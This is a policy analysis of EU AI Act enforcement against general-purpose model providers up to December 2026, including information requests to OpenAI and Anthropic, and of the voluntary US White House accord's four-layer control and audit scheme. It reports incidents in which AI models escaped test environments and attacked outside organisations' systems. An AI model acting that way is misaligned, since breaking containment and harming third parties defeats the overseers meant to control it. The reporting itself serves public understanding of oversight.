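### The European Commission's first requests

General-purpose AI models can perform many different tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. The European Commission has an easier job overseeing the developers of these models because there are relatively few of them and it knows who most of them are. Their duties are separate from the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year.

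Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has had four main powers, which 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by a Chinese business news outlet, lists by article:

- to request documents and information (Article 91);
- to evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92);
- to order the provider to take corrective measures (Article 93);
- to impose fines (Article 101).

The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). None of these powers depends on a complaint, but the AI Office has also opened complaint channels for the public, whistleblowers, and firms that build on the models.

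The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Henna Virkkunen described them in an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and can be fined if it ignores that too.

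The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It contacted developers that hadn't published a required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions. New York City can't easily make this kind of check, because a missing bias audit may only mean that the employer doesn't use a covered tool. The Commission already knows that these companies develop general-purpose models, so a missing summary is a much stronger sign of a violation.

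The first requests came a few weeks after two serious incidents, so this is a weaker example of acting before harm than it first appears. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic, another AI developer, then said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

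### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

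The cases may depend on whether the AI Act's exemption for research applies. Both incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could demand better controls on released models but would have little power over the tests in which the damage occurred.

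### Has anyone paid an AI Act fine?

Nobody can have been fined under the AI Act for missing logs, incomplete documentation or inadequate human oversight of a high-risk system, because those duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Some websites report fines for breaches of the Act's high-risk rules, but those reports are wrong.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, added to the confusion in September 2026 when he said "The AI Act is fully enforced" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents. His statement makes sense for general-purpose models, which the Commission can now restrict or recall, but it isn't true of the Act as a whole.

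Fines under other parts of the Act are legally possible. The first eight of its bans on specific practices took effect in February 2025, and transparency rules followed in August 2026. But no such fine appears in reports on the Commission's enforcement up to early December 2026, and the Commission had done no more than request information from OpenAI and Anthropic.

National authorities will do much of the enforcement of the high-risk rules, and many countries have been slow to prepare. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would serve as their single point of contact for market surveillance, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so. Financial supervisors already know which banks they oversee and can inspect those banks' credit models. An authority responsible for hiring tools may start with much the same problem as New York City, because almost any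 employer could be using one.

### Outside auditors under the White House accord

The United States has tried a voluntary approach for the most advanced AI models. On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

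1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

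On paper this is more thorough than Local Law 144, which requires a single annual test. An outside auditor could, for instance, find an open internet connection in a test environment before a model uses it. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord originally set no dates. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting by 31 January as well, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

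The auditors therefore have to be in place a month before the standards they would presumably use, which each company sets for itself. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors also have no deadline to finish their work. A company could meet every December deadline without anyone having examined any of its controls.

The auditors will report to a board committee at the company that hired them. The terms Mascellino describes don't require the company to publish the findings or send them to the government. Some New York employers broke the law by keeping private the results of audits they had paid for, but an AI company could do the same without violating the accord.
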